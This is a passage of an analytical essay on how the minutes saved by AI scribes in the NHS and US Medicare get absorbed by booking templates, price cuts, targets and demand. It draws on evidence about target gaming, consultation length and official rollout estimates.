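Rewarding volume also affects which patients get the saved time. Mathieson, in *Take aim at NHS targets*, recounts that in the early 1990s the NHS judged health authorities, which bought care for their areas, by how much approved activity they got for each pound. John Appleby, then at the King's Fund, recalled that some authorities concentrated on the operations that most improved that ratio. A clinic could similarly use saved minutes to see more simple cases.

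### Appointment slots

Managers turn saved time into visits by changing the booking template. An executive at Meditech, which sells electronic records, told Healthcare Dive that filling saved time with patients is "an organizational decision". Seth Howard of Epic, a competing vendor, said productivity gains such as fewer missed appointments often give doctors more visits.

The scattered minutes can be combined by shortening every slot to thirteen minutes, so that seventeen patients take 221 of the session's 225 minutes. But the two minutes saved per visit is an average. If the scribe saves four minutes on a simple visit and none on a complicated one, the complicated visit overruns, and the session has only four spare minutes to make up for it. The doctor then cuts a patient short or stays late, but the manager sees only that seventeen slots were filled. Adding two full-length slots at the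 end of the session is gentler, because the doctor can still use time saved on easy visits for harder ones.

Microsoft claims in its marketing that clinicians save five minutes per visit and that each gains thirteen extra appointment slots per month. At that rate, a doctor who sees fifteen patients a day for twenty days a month would save 25 hours, while thirteen twenty-minute slots would use a little over four. Both numbers come from a company selling the product, but if they are roughly right, most of the saved time is not used for extra appointments.

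GP practices can change their appointment templates quickly when a target requires it. Bevan and Hood recount that during the 2005 election campaign a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that the target for GPs to see patients within 48 hours had stopped people booking further ahead. Practices could meet the target by refusing advance bookings, so patients who wanted an appointment the following week, perhaps with a doctor they knew, could not book one.

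### Budgets cut in advance

A payer can also lower its prices in expectation of savings that the clinic has not yet made. Each year NHS England raises its prices for expected inflation and lowers them by an efficiency factor. For 2026/27 it estimated that costs would rise by 3.24% and set the efficiency factor at 2.0%, in line with the government's national productivity target. Prices therefore rise by about 1.2%, and hospitals have to cover the rest of the cost increase.

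NHS England argues in Annex D that a 2% factor is "not unreasonable" because acute hospitals raised productivity by 2.7% in 2024/25. Past gains therefore help to justify the next demand on hospitals. The factor applies to every hospital that uses the prices, including those that have not bought an AI scribe and those whose doctors save no time with one.

In the example clinic, a 2% cut means the doctor would have to see 15.3 patients a session instead of 15 for income to keep up with costs, or about one extra patient every three sessions. If the factor stayed at 2% and the clinic found no other savings, it would need both extra slots after about six years just to keep up. Managers would then have no half hour to give to patients, even though nobody had decided against longer conversations.

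NHS England says that if it sets prices too low, hospitals may run deficits, quality may fall and some services may close. If it sets them too high, it says, the local bodies that buy care will run out of money and buy less care, which also harms patients.

A payer can also move money from one type of care to another. In the same scheme, NHS England cut the price of the main cataract operations by 20% and used the money to raise prices for other eye care, including a 19% rise for complex work. Whatever the reason for the cut, a hospital that had become faster at cataract surgery would lose much of its gain, while patients with complicated eye disease might benefit.

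Medicare's version is more explicit about technology. The final rule for 2026 cut work RVUs by 2.5% for nearly all services that are not time-based, and CMS will recalculate the cut every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). CMS calculated the cut by adding up five years of a national productivity adjustment. Regulators reasoned that these services become easier as technology and workflows improve, so Medicare overpays for them (Healthcare Dive, 2025). A surgeon would have to do about 2.6% more procedures to earn the same work RVUs.

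CMS exempted office visits, where doctors mostly use scribes, so this cut does not absorb the minutes a scribe saves there. But CMS also proposed to rely less on surveys of doctors and more on direct studies of how long services take. Surveys very likely overstate the time, and CMS points out that the respondents have a financial interest in the answers. If CMS extended this approach to office visits, a good study showing that scribes shorten them could become evidence for paying less.

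### Demand that grows when waits fall

Suppose the clinic runs one session a week, receives fifteen referrals a week and has 104 people waiting. With two extra slots, it sees seventeen patients a week and clears the queue in a year. But a shorter queue may attract more people. GPs may refer patients they would otherwise have treated, and someone who had put up with a sore knee may decide to ask for help. With one extra referral a week, clearing the queue takes two years. With two, the queue never shrinks, and the doctor sees 13% more patients with no improvement in waits.

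Nobody in the clinic decides this, so it is harder to resist than a new target. The manager sees that the queue is still 104 people long and asks for more slots. Patients' response to shorter waits will vary by condition, and demand can also rise for other reasons. In English accident and emergency (A&E) departments, for example, attendances rose in the early 2000s while waits fell, but attendances may have been rising anyway.

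Using the saved minutes to see more patients still does some good if those patients needed care and had given up on getting it, though the doctor and the clinic's existing patients may not notice any change.

### What official productivity statistics count

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures health service output with a better method than counting visits. It counts treatments, appointments, scans and tests and weights each by its cost, so one more hip replacement adds far more than one more blood test. It then compares that output with inputs of staff, goods and services, and the wear on buildings and equipment. The ONS measures staff mainly as full-time equivalents, which would not capture the doctor's unpaid half hour.

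ONS then adjusts output for quality in three ways. For hospital procedures, it uses survival soon after treatment, estimates of how much the treatment improves health, and waiting times. For general practice, it uses practices' results on clinical indicators for common conditions such as diabetes and asthma. It also uses national surveys of patients' experience in hospital wards, A&E, mental health services, general practice and dentistry. The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity measurement issues, trends, challenges and outlook* describes the United Kingdom as a leader in this kind of measurement.

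Even so, spending two more minutes with a patient would raise measured output only in limited circumstances. In general practice, it would do so if patients gave more positive answers in the survey or their diabetes was better controlled. In a hospital outpatient clinic, the extra time would mostly go unmeasured, because ONS does not list a survey of ordinary outpatients among its sources. Seeing the two extra patients instead would raise measured output as soon as the clinic recorded their visits.

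A longer conversation that prevents a return visit can reduce measured output, because the clinic counts one fewer visit unless it fills the slot. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) discusses a similar problem with preventive care, whose value lies in treatment that people never need. In another of its examples, a hospital moves simple knee replacements to day surgery, which is cheaper and so has a lower weight. The hospital's output then appears to fall, although it treats the same number of knees. ONS planned to correct this for many hospital procedures from spring 2025, but the problem of measuring prevention is still unsolved.

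Shorter waits hardly count in the statistics either. ONS adjusts for waiting times only in planned hospital treatment, and it spreads the benefit of a shorter wait over the patient's remaining life, so the UK Statistics Authority calls the effect "trivial". If a patient has thirty years to live, waiting half a year less affects under 2% of that time. The statistics therefore credit the volume of treatment but understate the benefits of longer conversations and of shorter waits, which are the main benefit of seeing more patients.

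The timing of these figures also makes it hard to see the effect of AI scribes. ONS's quarterly estimates include no changes in quality after 2023, and its figures for 2024 and 2025 will stay provisional until it completes the annual adjustment. NHS England publishes a separate estimate, but it covers only acute hospitals, so it cannot show what happened in general practice.

### The record of targets before AI

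From 2001 the English health department gave each NHS organisation an annual star rating, based on about fifty measures that included a few key targets. It published the ratings, and managers of organisations that did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". To study it, they collected official performance data, audits, inspections and surveys up to about 2005.

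Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of A&E patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Some ambulance services reached just 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients waiting that long were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

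Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times, and Bevan and Hood show a suspicious spike in recorded times at exactly eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured performance. One hospital trust met a target for admitting emergency patients to a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

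In the worst case, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and probably more. The hospital had shifted clinicians' time from follow-up patients to new ones. Minutes saved by AI would be even easier to shift towards a target, because no existing patient would have to lose an appointment.

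Bevan and Hood fault such targets for assuming that the measured part of care can stand for the whole and that people will not manipulate the measurements. They cite Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated after the British government failed to control inflation with targets for the money supply. Under this law, a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes", because people change their behaviour when they know how others will use the data. The law also applies to targets meant to protect conversation. If managers rewarded doctors for longer consultations, some would leave the record open after the patient had gone to make the consultation look longer.

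In the studies that Bevan and Hood review, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their targets. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real. That seems slightly too cautious for A&E, because their own sources include patient surveys. The share of patients who said they had been through the department within four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. Hospitals officially reported 96% for 2004/05, so they overstated their performance, but waits do seem to have become shorter.

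In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) extended the analysis from health to other public services, using documents and interviews with senior officials in central government. Hood found the same three kinds of gaming in these services as in the Soviet Union: ratchet effects, performance that clusters around the target, and neglect of whatever the target leaves out. Bevan and Hood did not propose abolishing targets, because the alternatives also have failings. They wanted independent audits of the data, less predictable checks and more inspectors visiting in person.

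### The Productive Ward

In 2007 the NHS introduced a programme called Productive Ward: Releasing Time to Care in English acute hospitals. Nurses looked for wasted effort on their own wards and reorganised the work, aiming to spend more time on direct patient care.

Early reports were enthusiastic. An evaluation for London's health authority, cited by Hospital Healthcare Europe, found that the median share of time on direct care rose by 13% and patient satisfaction by 7%. The same article quotes a claim that the programme gave patients an extra 500,000 hours with nurses in a year, equivalent to 255 full-time nurses. That assumes each nurse spends about 1,960 hours a year with patients, or more than 37 hours a week for all 52 weeks. Nurses also take holidays and write notes, so the comparison is a poor guide to what the hours were worth.

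Robert and Maben (2019), in *10-year impact of a ward-level quality improvement intervention*, revisited the programme a decade later, using two national surveys, telephone interviews and detailed studies of six hospital trusts, including the trusts' old audit data. According to a summary by the University of Southampton, whose researchers took part, "little robust evidence remains" of a sustained increase in nurses' time on direct care, or of a better experience for staff or patients. Some ward practices had lasted, and many trusts had used ideas from the programme in later improvement work, but trusts had not kept it going as a continuous effort.

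The early gains may still have been real, and this evidence does not show when they ended. But the Productive Ward had an easier task than an AI scribe in one respect, because its stated purpose was time with patients. King's College London's *New report shows lasting but varying legacies from the Productive Ward* attributes the differences between hospitals to the programme's design and to how well each hospital resourced and carried it out. A hospital that wants to keep saved minutes for patients would probably have to keep measuring and protecting that time for years after installing the software.

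### Patients whom targets protect

A waiting-time target is one of the few things that make a manager act on behalf of someone who has waited eleven months for a first appointment, or a patient waiting in an ambulance or on a trolley. Unlike a patient already in the consulting room, they cannot ask the doctor for another two minutes.

Long waits were a chronic problem in the NHS for forty years before the star ratings. In Northern Ireland, which lacked the pressure of a target, more than one in five patients on the list for planned admission in March 2003 had waited over a year. These waits suggest that doctors would not necessarily use time well if managers stopped measuring their work, as some critics of new public management imply they would.

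The target protects only patients whose waits it counts. The eye patients who went blind were waiting for follow-up appointments, which it did not count. Had it covered them too, the hospital would have had a reason to look for the extra time elsewhere, and thirty spare minutes in each clinic would have been a good first source.

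## Whether consultation length is a good measure of care

In February 2026 Ecuador's social security institute cut appointments for reviewing test results or renewing prescriptions to ten minutes so that its doctors could see more patients each day. Non-surgical specialist visits stayed at twenty minutes. Officials presented the change as a gain in efficiency. Quiroz-Cárdenas, Quiroz-Cárdenas and López-Gil (2026) replied in *Is 10 minutes sufficient?* that health systems should treat the length of follow-up visits as an indicator of quality and set minimum standards that reflect how ill the patients are.

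A manager who wants more consultations from the same staff will count shorter ones as an improvement. But the World Health Organization and the International Network for the Rational Use of Drugs use average consultation length as a quality indicator, and by that standard a shorter consultation is usually a bad sign.

English GPs face pressure both to lengthen appointments and to see more patients. In *Safe working in general practice in England guidance*, the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, strongly recommends that appointments average 15 minutes. The GP contract sets no length, and many practices still book patients every ten minutes. In *‘Don’t work more than 3 days straight’*, a study of GPs' working conditions, one practitioner expected longer appointments to damage the practice's reputation because it would see fewer patients a day. A GP partner at another practice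 had already moved to 14-minute appointments.

### How long consultations last

*International variations in primary care physician consultation time* (Irving et al., 2017) reviewed 178 studies covering more than 28 million consultations in 67 countries. Average consultation length ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries, home to about half the world's population, the average was five minutes or less. Researchers timed the visits in many ways, from video recordings to surveys of doctors, and Irving and colleagues rated only 40% of the studies as good.

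*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) covers 422 newer studies from 81 countries. GP visits averaged 13.4 minutes. Across all types of health worker, visits averaged 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones, though the low-income figure comes from only four studies.

Irving and colleagues also checked whether countries with longer consultations had better outcomes. These countries had fewer hospital admissions for diabetes, but not for asthma or chronic lung disease, and emergency department attendance did not differ significantly. Their patients were not significantly more satisfied with the time they got. Of the ten outcomes tested, three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, all narrowly. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false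 positive, so the diabetes result is weak support for longer visits.

Consultations can also be longer because patients are sicker. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports on a study of more than 500 million British health records. Between 2005 and 2019, patients saw or phoned their GP less often each year, but each consultation took around a third longer. The researchers attributed this mainly to more people having several long-term conditions.

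Recent English data on general practice give detailed counts of appointments but little information about their length. NHS England's *Appointments in General Practice, May 2026* (2026) counts 30.0 million appointments that month, 44.5% of them with a GP and 60.5% face to face, but its summary gives no average length. When a member of Parliament asked for the average, the health minister Stephen Kinnock gave no figure in his written answer, *General Practitioners* (2026), and pointed to the same data. *NHSE Appointment Data June 2026* (2026), from Wessex LMCs, a body that represents GPs, converts 1.4 million missed appointments into about 294,000 lost hours by assuming 12.5 minutes per appointment, but gives no source for that assumption.

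The data set records how long individual appointments last, but the recorded length depends on when staff click a button. NHS England's *Appointments in general practice*, a guide to the statistics, explains that EMIS, one of the main record systems, times an appointment from when someone marks the patient as sent in to when someone marks the patient as having left. If nobody records the departure, the appointment has no recorded duration. EMIS cannot time video appointments or home visits.

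An AI scribe could change these recorded times even if doctors and patients talk for just as long as before. For example, a doctor who used to type the note before marking the patient as gone might now mark the patient as gone first and check the scribe's draft later, which would shorten the recorded consultation.

### What happens when doctors get longer slots

Doctors with longer average consultations tend to prescribe less, give more lifestyle advice and have more satisfied patients. But these doctors may differ in other ways, so a more useful test is to give the same doctors more time. Wilson, Childs and colleagues (2016) found five such experiments for their Cochrane review of medical evidence, *Interventions to increase or decrease the length of primary care physicians’ consultation*. All five were in the UK, four were more than 25 years old, and only two allocated patients at random.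 Wilson and colleagues had very low confidence in the results and concluded that there was not enough evidence to support or reject longer appointments.

The experiments do show that lengthening a slot may not lengthen the consultation by as much. In one, two doctors saw patients in slots of five, ten or fifteen minutes, and the consultations averaged 6.6, 8.0 and 9.2 minutes. The doctors ran late with five-minute slots and had an average of nearly six minutes left over with fifteen-minute slots. Going from five to fifteen minutes gave patients only about a quarter of the extra time. At that rate, adding two minutes to every slot would lengthen the average consultation by about thirty seconds.

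The trial with the most practices involved 16 doctors who normally booked patients every 5 to 7.5 minutes. Ten-minute slots lengthened their average consultation by about a minute, to 8.25 minutes. The doctors recorded blood pressure in 24% of visits instead of 19%, and were less stressed by the end of the session. Among smokers, 32% said the doctor had discussed smoking, up from 20%. There was no measurable change in patients' satisfaction and little change in prescribing.

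This trial also shows how a measure taken from the medical record can mislead. Doctors recorded health advice in 15.5% of the longer appointments and 8.8% of the usual ones. But in a sample of consultations that were audio recorded, they discussed a health topic in 28.4% of the longer appointments and 24.4% of the usual ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra time may have gone into writing advice down. An AI scribe that notes everything the doctor says could similarly increase recorded advice without patients receiving any more of it.

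The British Medical Association argues that longer appointments reduce the need for repeat contacts, as Sauerbrei also suggested. Four of the experiments measured this and found no consistent pattern. In the two-doctor practice, 30% of patients returned within four weeks after a five-minute slot, 29% after a ten-minute one and 31% after a fifteen-minute one. However, these consultations grew by less than three minutes, so the results are weak evidence about whether much longer visits could reduce repeat contacts.

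Wilson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the experiments did not reproduce the benefits seen among slower doctors. A brief change in slot length, with no clear purpose, may not be enough to change how doctors behave. Or long consultations may be a habit of doctors who are already attentive to patients, in which case making a hurried doctor take longer would not make that doctor attentive.

### CARE Plus in Glasgow

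When Wilson and colleagues published their review, they knew of one relevant trial still under way, CARE Plus. *The CARE Plus study* (Mercer, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2016) randomised eight general practices in very deprived parts of Glasgow, with 152 patients aged 30 to 65 who had five long-term conditions on average. Four practices carried on as usual. The other four offered much longer consultations, of 30 to 45 minutes, always with the same practitioner, who used the time to ask about the patient's priorities and agree a care plan. Staff also had training and support meetings, and patients received self-help materials.

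First consultations averaged 37 minutes. After six months, quality of life was better in the CARE Plus group, but by twelve months the difference was no longer significant. CARE Plus patients then scored lower on negative well-being, which covers low mood and anxiety, but energy, positive well-being and the overall score showed no significant improvement. The main benefit was to limit a decline that occurred in the comparison group.

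Mercer and colleagues estimated that the programme cost an extra £929 per patient and gained 0.076 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. That is £12,224 per quality-adjusted life year, well below the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS in England and Wales usually accepts. Both groups averaged eight consultations over the year, so the longer visits did not reduce the number of visits.

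CARE Plus is the best evidence here that a lot of extra time can be worth paying for, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from time, because patients also got continuity, trained staff and a plan. Mercer and colleagues point out that a large trial of self-management support without longer consultations had failed to help similar patients, which suggests that time matters. Their own trial was small, the patients knew which care they were getting, and the practices had volunteered and had experience with improvement projects.

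A 37-minute consultation takes 27 minutes more than a ten-minute slot. If an AI scribe saves two minutes per patient, a practice needs the time saved in thirteen or fourteen other consultations to offer one that long. Giving every patient two more minutes is a different policy, and CARE Plus is not evidence for it.

### Visit length and prescribing

Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, studied much smaller differences in time, using 8.1 million American primary care visits from 2017. They measured each visit's length from time stamps in the electronic record and compared longer and shorter visits to the same doctor, which removes fixed differences between doctors. They also adjusted for factors including the patient's age, insurance and conditions.

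Doctors prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 55.7% of visits for colds and similar infections. This rate was 0.11 percentage points lower for each extra minute the visit lasted. If the extra time caused the difference, adding two minutes to each visit would prevent about one inappropriate prescription in every 450 such visits. The rate of prescribing opioids together with benzodiazepines, a risky combination, was 3.4%, and it was 0.01 percentage points lower for each extra minute. Potentially inappropriate prescribing for older patients rose with visit length, but by too little to matter clinically.

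With samples this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Neprash and colleagues caution against treating these differences as causal, because a language barrier, for example, could affect both the length of a visit and the prescription. The outcomes cover only a small part of good care, and nobody measured whether longer visits led to better diagnoses.

Average consultation length doesn't show how time is divided among patients. In the same data, visits with five or more diagnoses lasted nine minutes longer than visits with one, as they should if doctors give more time to people with more problems. But patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, got half a minute less than commercially insured patients after adjustment for visit complexity. A clinic could raise its average by giving more time to patients who already get the most.

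More recent studies suggest that the value of extra minutes depends on the task. In *Content and timing of the 6–8 week maternal postnatal check* (2025), British GPs who spent less time on the check completed fewer of the recommended items, and those with longer slots spent longer on it. This is plausible for a visit with a long checklist, though the GPs were reporting on their own work. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (2026) describes a randomised trial among patients with severe hip or knee arthritis. The aid lengthened consultations by 3.9 minutes without clearly improving patients' ratings of how well the clinician had engaged them. With the aid, 35% gave the top score, compared with 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

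### What the minutes contain

Suppose a doctor spends eight minutes talking to a patient and three minutes typing while the patient waits. With a scribe, the doctor talks for nine minutes and checks the draft for one. The visit is a minute shorter, but the doctor spends a minute more talking to the patient. So the 8.2% fall in appointment length in an NHS evaluation, discussed in a later section, does not by itself show that patients got less attention.

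Visits can also get longer without patients getting more attention. The Health Foundation describes a study of nurses in an American hospital before and after it adopted electronic health records. Afterwards, the nurses spent significantly more time in patients' rooms but reported slightly lower caring efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could build a caring relationship with patients. The study suggested that a computer in the room may have interfered with the relationship between nurse and patient.

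The drop was slight, the nurses were rating themselves, and other things in the hospital may have changed too. Still, a manager who judged care by time at the bedside would have recorded a success. Time with the patient could be misleading in the same way when doctors use scribes, because a doctor who spends the saved minutes correcting a draft on the screen is in the room but is not giving the patient more attention.

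Small changes in consultation length are also hard to interpret because length ordinarily varies between practices. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* (2025) found a variation of about 2.5 minutes between practices in one English sample. That is more than a scribe typically saves, so a difference between a practice with a scribe and one without could easily be due to local habits rather than the software.

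### Other measures and how people could game them

Asking patients is the most direct alternative. In the 2026 GP Patient Survey, 87% of patients felt the professional had listened to them at their last appointment and 86% felt treated with care and concern, both similar to 2025, according to Healthwatch Milton Keynes' *National GP patient survey* (2026). Scores this high would make a modest improvement hard to detect, and the average can hide people who are badly served. Among patients who have difficulty seeing, hearing, speaking, reading or understanding, 13% said their practice never or almost never helped them communicate or understand information about their care, up from 11%.

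If pay depended on these ratings, a practice that ran its own survey could send it mainly to satisfied patients. An independent survey would prevent that, but doctors could still try to please patients in ways that harm them. Neprash and colleagues mention that clinicians may write a prescription to end a tense conversation. Paying them by ratings would give them another reason to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

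Continuity, often measured as the share of a patient's visits with the same clinician, would capture part of what CARE Plus offered. It is easy to count from records and harder to fake than a rating, but it does not show whether the doctor listened. A practice could also raise its score by refusing to book patients with anyone except their usual doctor, so that someone with a worrying symptom has to wait a week for that doctor to return from holiday.

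The rate of repeat visits is an imperfect measure of care. A good consultation should settle the problem, but patients sometimes need a return visit. A practice could also lower its recorded rate by making appointments harder to get, or by dealing with returning patients through online messages, because the national appointment data leave out consultations that staff do not book through the appointment system.

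Some researchers would count minutes per year rather than per visit. *A new marker of primary care utilization* proposes adding up the time a patient spends with a primary care doctor over a year. Israelis averaged 6.2 visits a year at about 10.4 minutes each, or a little over an hour in total. This measure would not penalise a practice for replacing three rushed visits with one long one. *General Practitioner Time Availability Per Inhabitant Per Year* divides doctors' time among the whole population, including people who never get an appointment. Like total minutes with patients, this figure does not show whether doctors had longer conversations or saw more patients. Doctors could inflate either measure by leaving the record open.

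Measures of clinical content, such as appropriate prescribing, are closer to what patients need, but they depend on what doctors write down. Neprash and colleagues warn that doctors may "code themselves out" of the antibiotic measure by recording a different diagnosis for which an antibiotic would be acceptable. An AI scribe that suggests diagnoses could make this easier.

Goodhart's law applies to all of these measures, so a health service would do better to use several together and tie pay to none of them. To help show where saved time goes, it would be useful to add an independent survey of patients on whether the clinician listened to the number of patients seen and the minutes spent with each. AI scribes could measure minutes of conversation from their recordings more accurately than click counts in EMIS do. But this would also let managers monitor doctors as closely as Sparrow and Hatherley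 feared, and a doctor under pressure to reach nine minutes could just talk more.

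## What official plans say the time is for

When a health service adopts AI scribes, officials usually announce what the saved time is for. These announcements matter because managers are accountable for the targets that come with them, although they don't show how clinicians later used the time. English officials have promised since 2019 that technology will give staff more time for patients, but the targets they set mostly reward treating more patients.

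### From the gift of time to a 2% target

Topol's 2019 review for the NHS presented saved time as a gift to staff. The Health Foundation traces the idea from that review to the NHS Long Term Workforce Plan of 2023, where it shaped "ambitious productivity aspirations", and to the government's productivity plan in the 2024 Spring Budget. By then policymakers hoped that freeing "time to care" would let the NHS provide more treatment. Once a workforce plan includes that hope, the time is hard to use for anything else. If planners expect technology to let each doctor treat more people, they can train fewer doctors, who will then need the saved time to keep up with demand.

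The 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025 again emphasised attention to patients. In the passage quoted in HTN's *10 year health plan notions* (2025), the government expected AI note-taking to help staff "do what they know best and focus on the patient". It also wanted every hospital to be "fully AI enabled" within the plan's ten years. Digital Health News' *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?* (2025) adds that the government planned a national purchasing framework for the technology in 2026 and 2027. But the 2025 spending review, which set the NHS's budget for the next three years, made the funding conditional on productivity rising by 2% a year.

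NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* (2025) followed that October with instructions for local managers. It requires trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, to plan for productivity growth of at least 2% a year and to deploy ambient voice technology "at pace". By March 2029, 92% of patients should start planned treatment within 18 weeks and 85% of A&E patients should wait no more than four hours. GP practices should see 90% of clinically urgent patients the same day. None of the headline commitments concerns how long a clinician spends with each patient. A summary by the consultancy Carnall Farrar, *NHSE medium term planning framework 2026/27 to 2028/29* (2025), lists support for scribes under better access to GPs, which means more people getting appointments rather than longer appointments.

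NHS England also wants hospitals to return to their pre-pandemic level of activity per full-time worker. A scribe helps with that goal only if doctors use the time it saves to do more of the work that NHS England counts.

The 2% annual target is well above the NHS's historical growth. In *Productivity plan*, a paper for NHS England's board, interim finance chief O'Mahony (2026) put that growth at about 0.6% a year. Over four years, this compounds to 2.4%, compared with 8.2% at the target rate. O'Mahony estimated that reaching the target would save £17 billion.

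NHS England planned to publish productivity growth for every trust each month from February 2026 and to include productivity in the framework behind its public league tables. The UK government (2025) was developing a productivity index to hold local NHS systems to account. O'Mahony concedes that the trust-level measure does not yet capture the outcomes of care directly. Longer conversations with patients would therefore add little to a trust's measured productivity, as in the ONS statistics.

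O'Mahony's example of useful AI is about throughput. At Buckinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust, an automated assistant called Dora telephones patients three weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery to ask about symptoms and answer common questions. The hospital team uses the patients' replies to decide who needs follow-up. O'Mahony writes that this frees clinicians' time "to deliver care to more patients" with the same workforce. O'Mahony also acknowledges that the NHS has "historically underperformed" at turning technology's potential into results, and suggests changing payment rules to reward the use of technology.

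### The January 2026 announcement

On 16 January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 scribe suppliers and urged NHS organisations to use it. The suppliers certify themselves and each organisation still does its own buying, so the registry was not yet the purchasing framework the government had planned.

This announcement, mentioned earlier, promised that the two or three minutes saved per consultation would go to both face-to-face care and other patients. It opened with a stronger claim than its title, that doctors could spend "up to a quarter more time with their patients".

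Both promises could come true if a scribe saved enough time. Suppose a doctor has a twenty-minute appointment, with twelve minutes of conversation and eight of typing. The scribe would have to save five minutes of typing, three for a quarter more conversation and two to end the appointment early and make room for other patients. If it saves only the two or three minutes in the announcement, the clinic has to choose between more conversation and more patients.

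The official advice on using scribes is no clearer. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists more time for "providing care rather than documenting it" among the benefits, along with cost savings and efficiency. The five steps in its quick checklist cover clinical safety, data protection, integration with other systems, controls and monitoring, but none involves deciding how to use the saved time. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) says further guidance will follow during 2026 and 2027, including on evaluation. Trusts that followed the instruction to move quickly may therefore have started before they had national advice on measuring the results.

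### From one emergency department to 9,259 consultations a day

On 4 July 2026 NHS England announced a national rollout of AI scribes as part of a £10 billion technology programme. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (NHS England, 2026) says a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital "found" that using the technology across A&E in England could create space for over 9,000 extra consultations a day. This figure is an estimate from a calculator that York Health Economics Consortium built for the hospital, not a count of observed consultations. The hospital published the results in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

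The calculation starts with 24 clinicians in the emergency department of St George's Hospital in south London. Before using the scribe, each saw about eight patients a shift and spent twelve minutes per patient on notes. The scribe roughly halved that time, which saved 47 minutes a shift, and the clinicians saw 13.4% more patients. York assumed that clinicians could use 80% of the saved time to see patients and concluded that each could see one more per shift. The unrounded number was about 0.84, judging by the value York put on it. Multiplied by the 11,055 full-time-equivalent A&E doctors in England, that gives 9,259 extra attendances if each doctor works one shift. York valued each attendance at its average cost of £323.47 and assumed 220 shifts a year per doctor, which comes to £658.9 million a year.

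| Assumption | Figure used | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Other departments would get the same results | 24 clinicians stand in for 11,055 doctors | Staffing, patients and record systems differ between hospitals |
| Clinicians can reuse the saved time for patients | 80% | York assumed this share and did not measure it |
| Patients seen per shift before the scribe | 8 | The evaluation's own A&E analysis gives 9.1 |
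| Shifts per doctor | 220 a year | The daily total has every doctor on shift at once |
| Value of an extra attendance | £323.47 | This is an average cost, not income or money saved |
| Extra patients are there to treat | Unstated | A&E departments do not control how many people come |

The daily total is too high even if the other assumptions hold. A doctor who works 220 shifts a year is on duty on about 60% of days, so about 6,660 of the 11,055 would be at work on an average day. They would see about 5,580 extra patients, not 9,259. The annual total does not have this error because it is based on 220 shifts per doctor.

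The £658.9 million corresponds to about two million extra attendances a year, not to money the NHS could spend on something else. The NHS would have to pay for the tests, drugs and nursing those patients needed. The extra attendances would also happen only if more people came to A&E. If the same number came as before, faster doctors would shorten the queue, a real benefit that £323.47 per attendance does not measure.

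The result also depends heavily on the 80% assumption. When the Health Foundation asked clinicians in eight professional groups how they would use three freed hours a week, they allocated 27% of the time to patient care. If York's estimate scales in proportion, replacing 80% with 27% reduces the £658.9 million to about £222 million. The survey question was hypothetical and not specific to A&E, where 27% may be too low because a doctor who finishes early can pick up the next patient.

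York valued the saved documentation time separately, at £93 an hour, which came to £176.7 million a year. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH led trial of AI scribe technology shows transformative benefits* describes the £658 million as "additional" to this. TORTUS, the company that supplied the scribe, adds the two and advertises £834 million in combined annual benefit. This counts much of the benefit twice, because the £658 million is largely the value of the patients doctors could see in the minutes already counted in the £176.7 million.

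York warned that the data came from one hospital and a few clinicians, and that how much time clinicians actually spend on care would depend on staffing, shift patterns and local pressures. NHS England left these warnings out of its July announcement.

### Whether saved minutes become appointments or money

Shand and Morris published their commentary for the Nuffield Trust less than three weeks after the January announcement. They accept that scribes can reduce documentation time, but argue that saving two minutes per consultation "does not automatically create an extra appointment slot" or save any cash. They point out that most evaluations measure only the time saved.

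Shand and Morris propose a logic model, a step-by-step account of how a tool should lead to its benefits. It starts with the software, training and changes to working routines, then covers how staff use the tool and what it produces, such as shorter documentation time. The last step is what the saved time should make possible, which might be safer care, less burnout or more capacity. York's calculator uses an assumed percentage to link the time saved to that outcome. The next phase of the national evaluation that Shand and Morris work on will examine this link in NHS organisations, but the rollout is going ahead before the results are available.

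Their objection is weaker in A&E, where the next patient is usually already waiting. But NHS England chose to begin the July rollout with hospital appointments that don't require an overnight stay. In those clinics, extra visits depend on changes to the booking template, though the planning framework does tell trusts to review and standardise their templates. NHS England is therefore promoting the rollout with a throughput estimate from A&E, even though it starts in the clinics where that estimate is least likely to apply.

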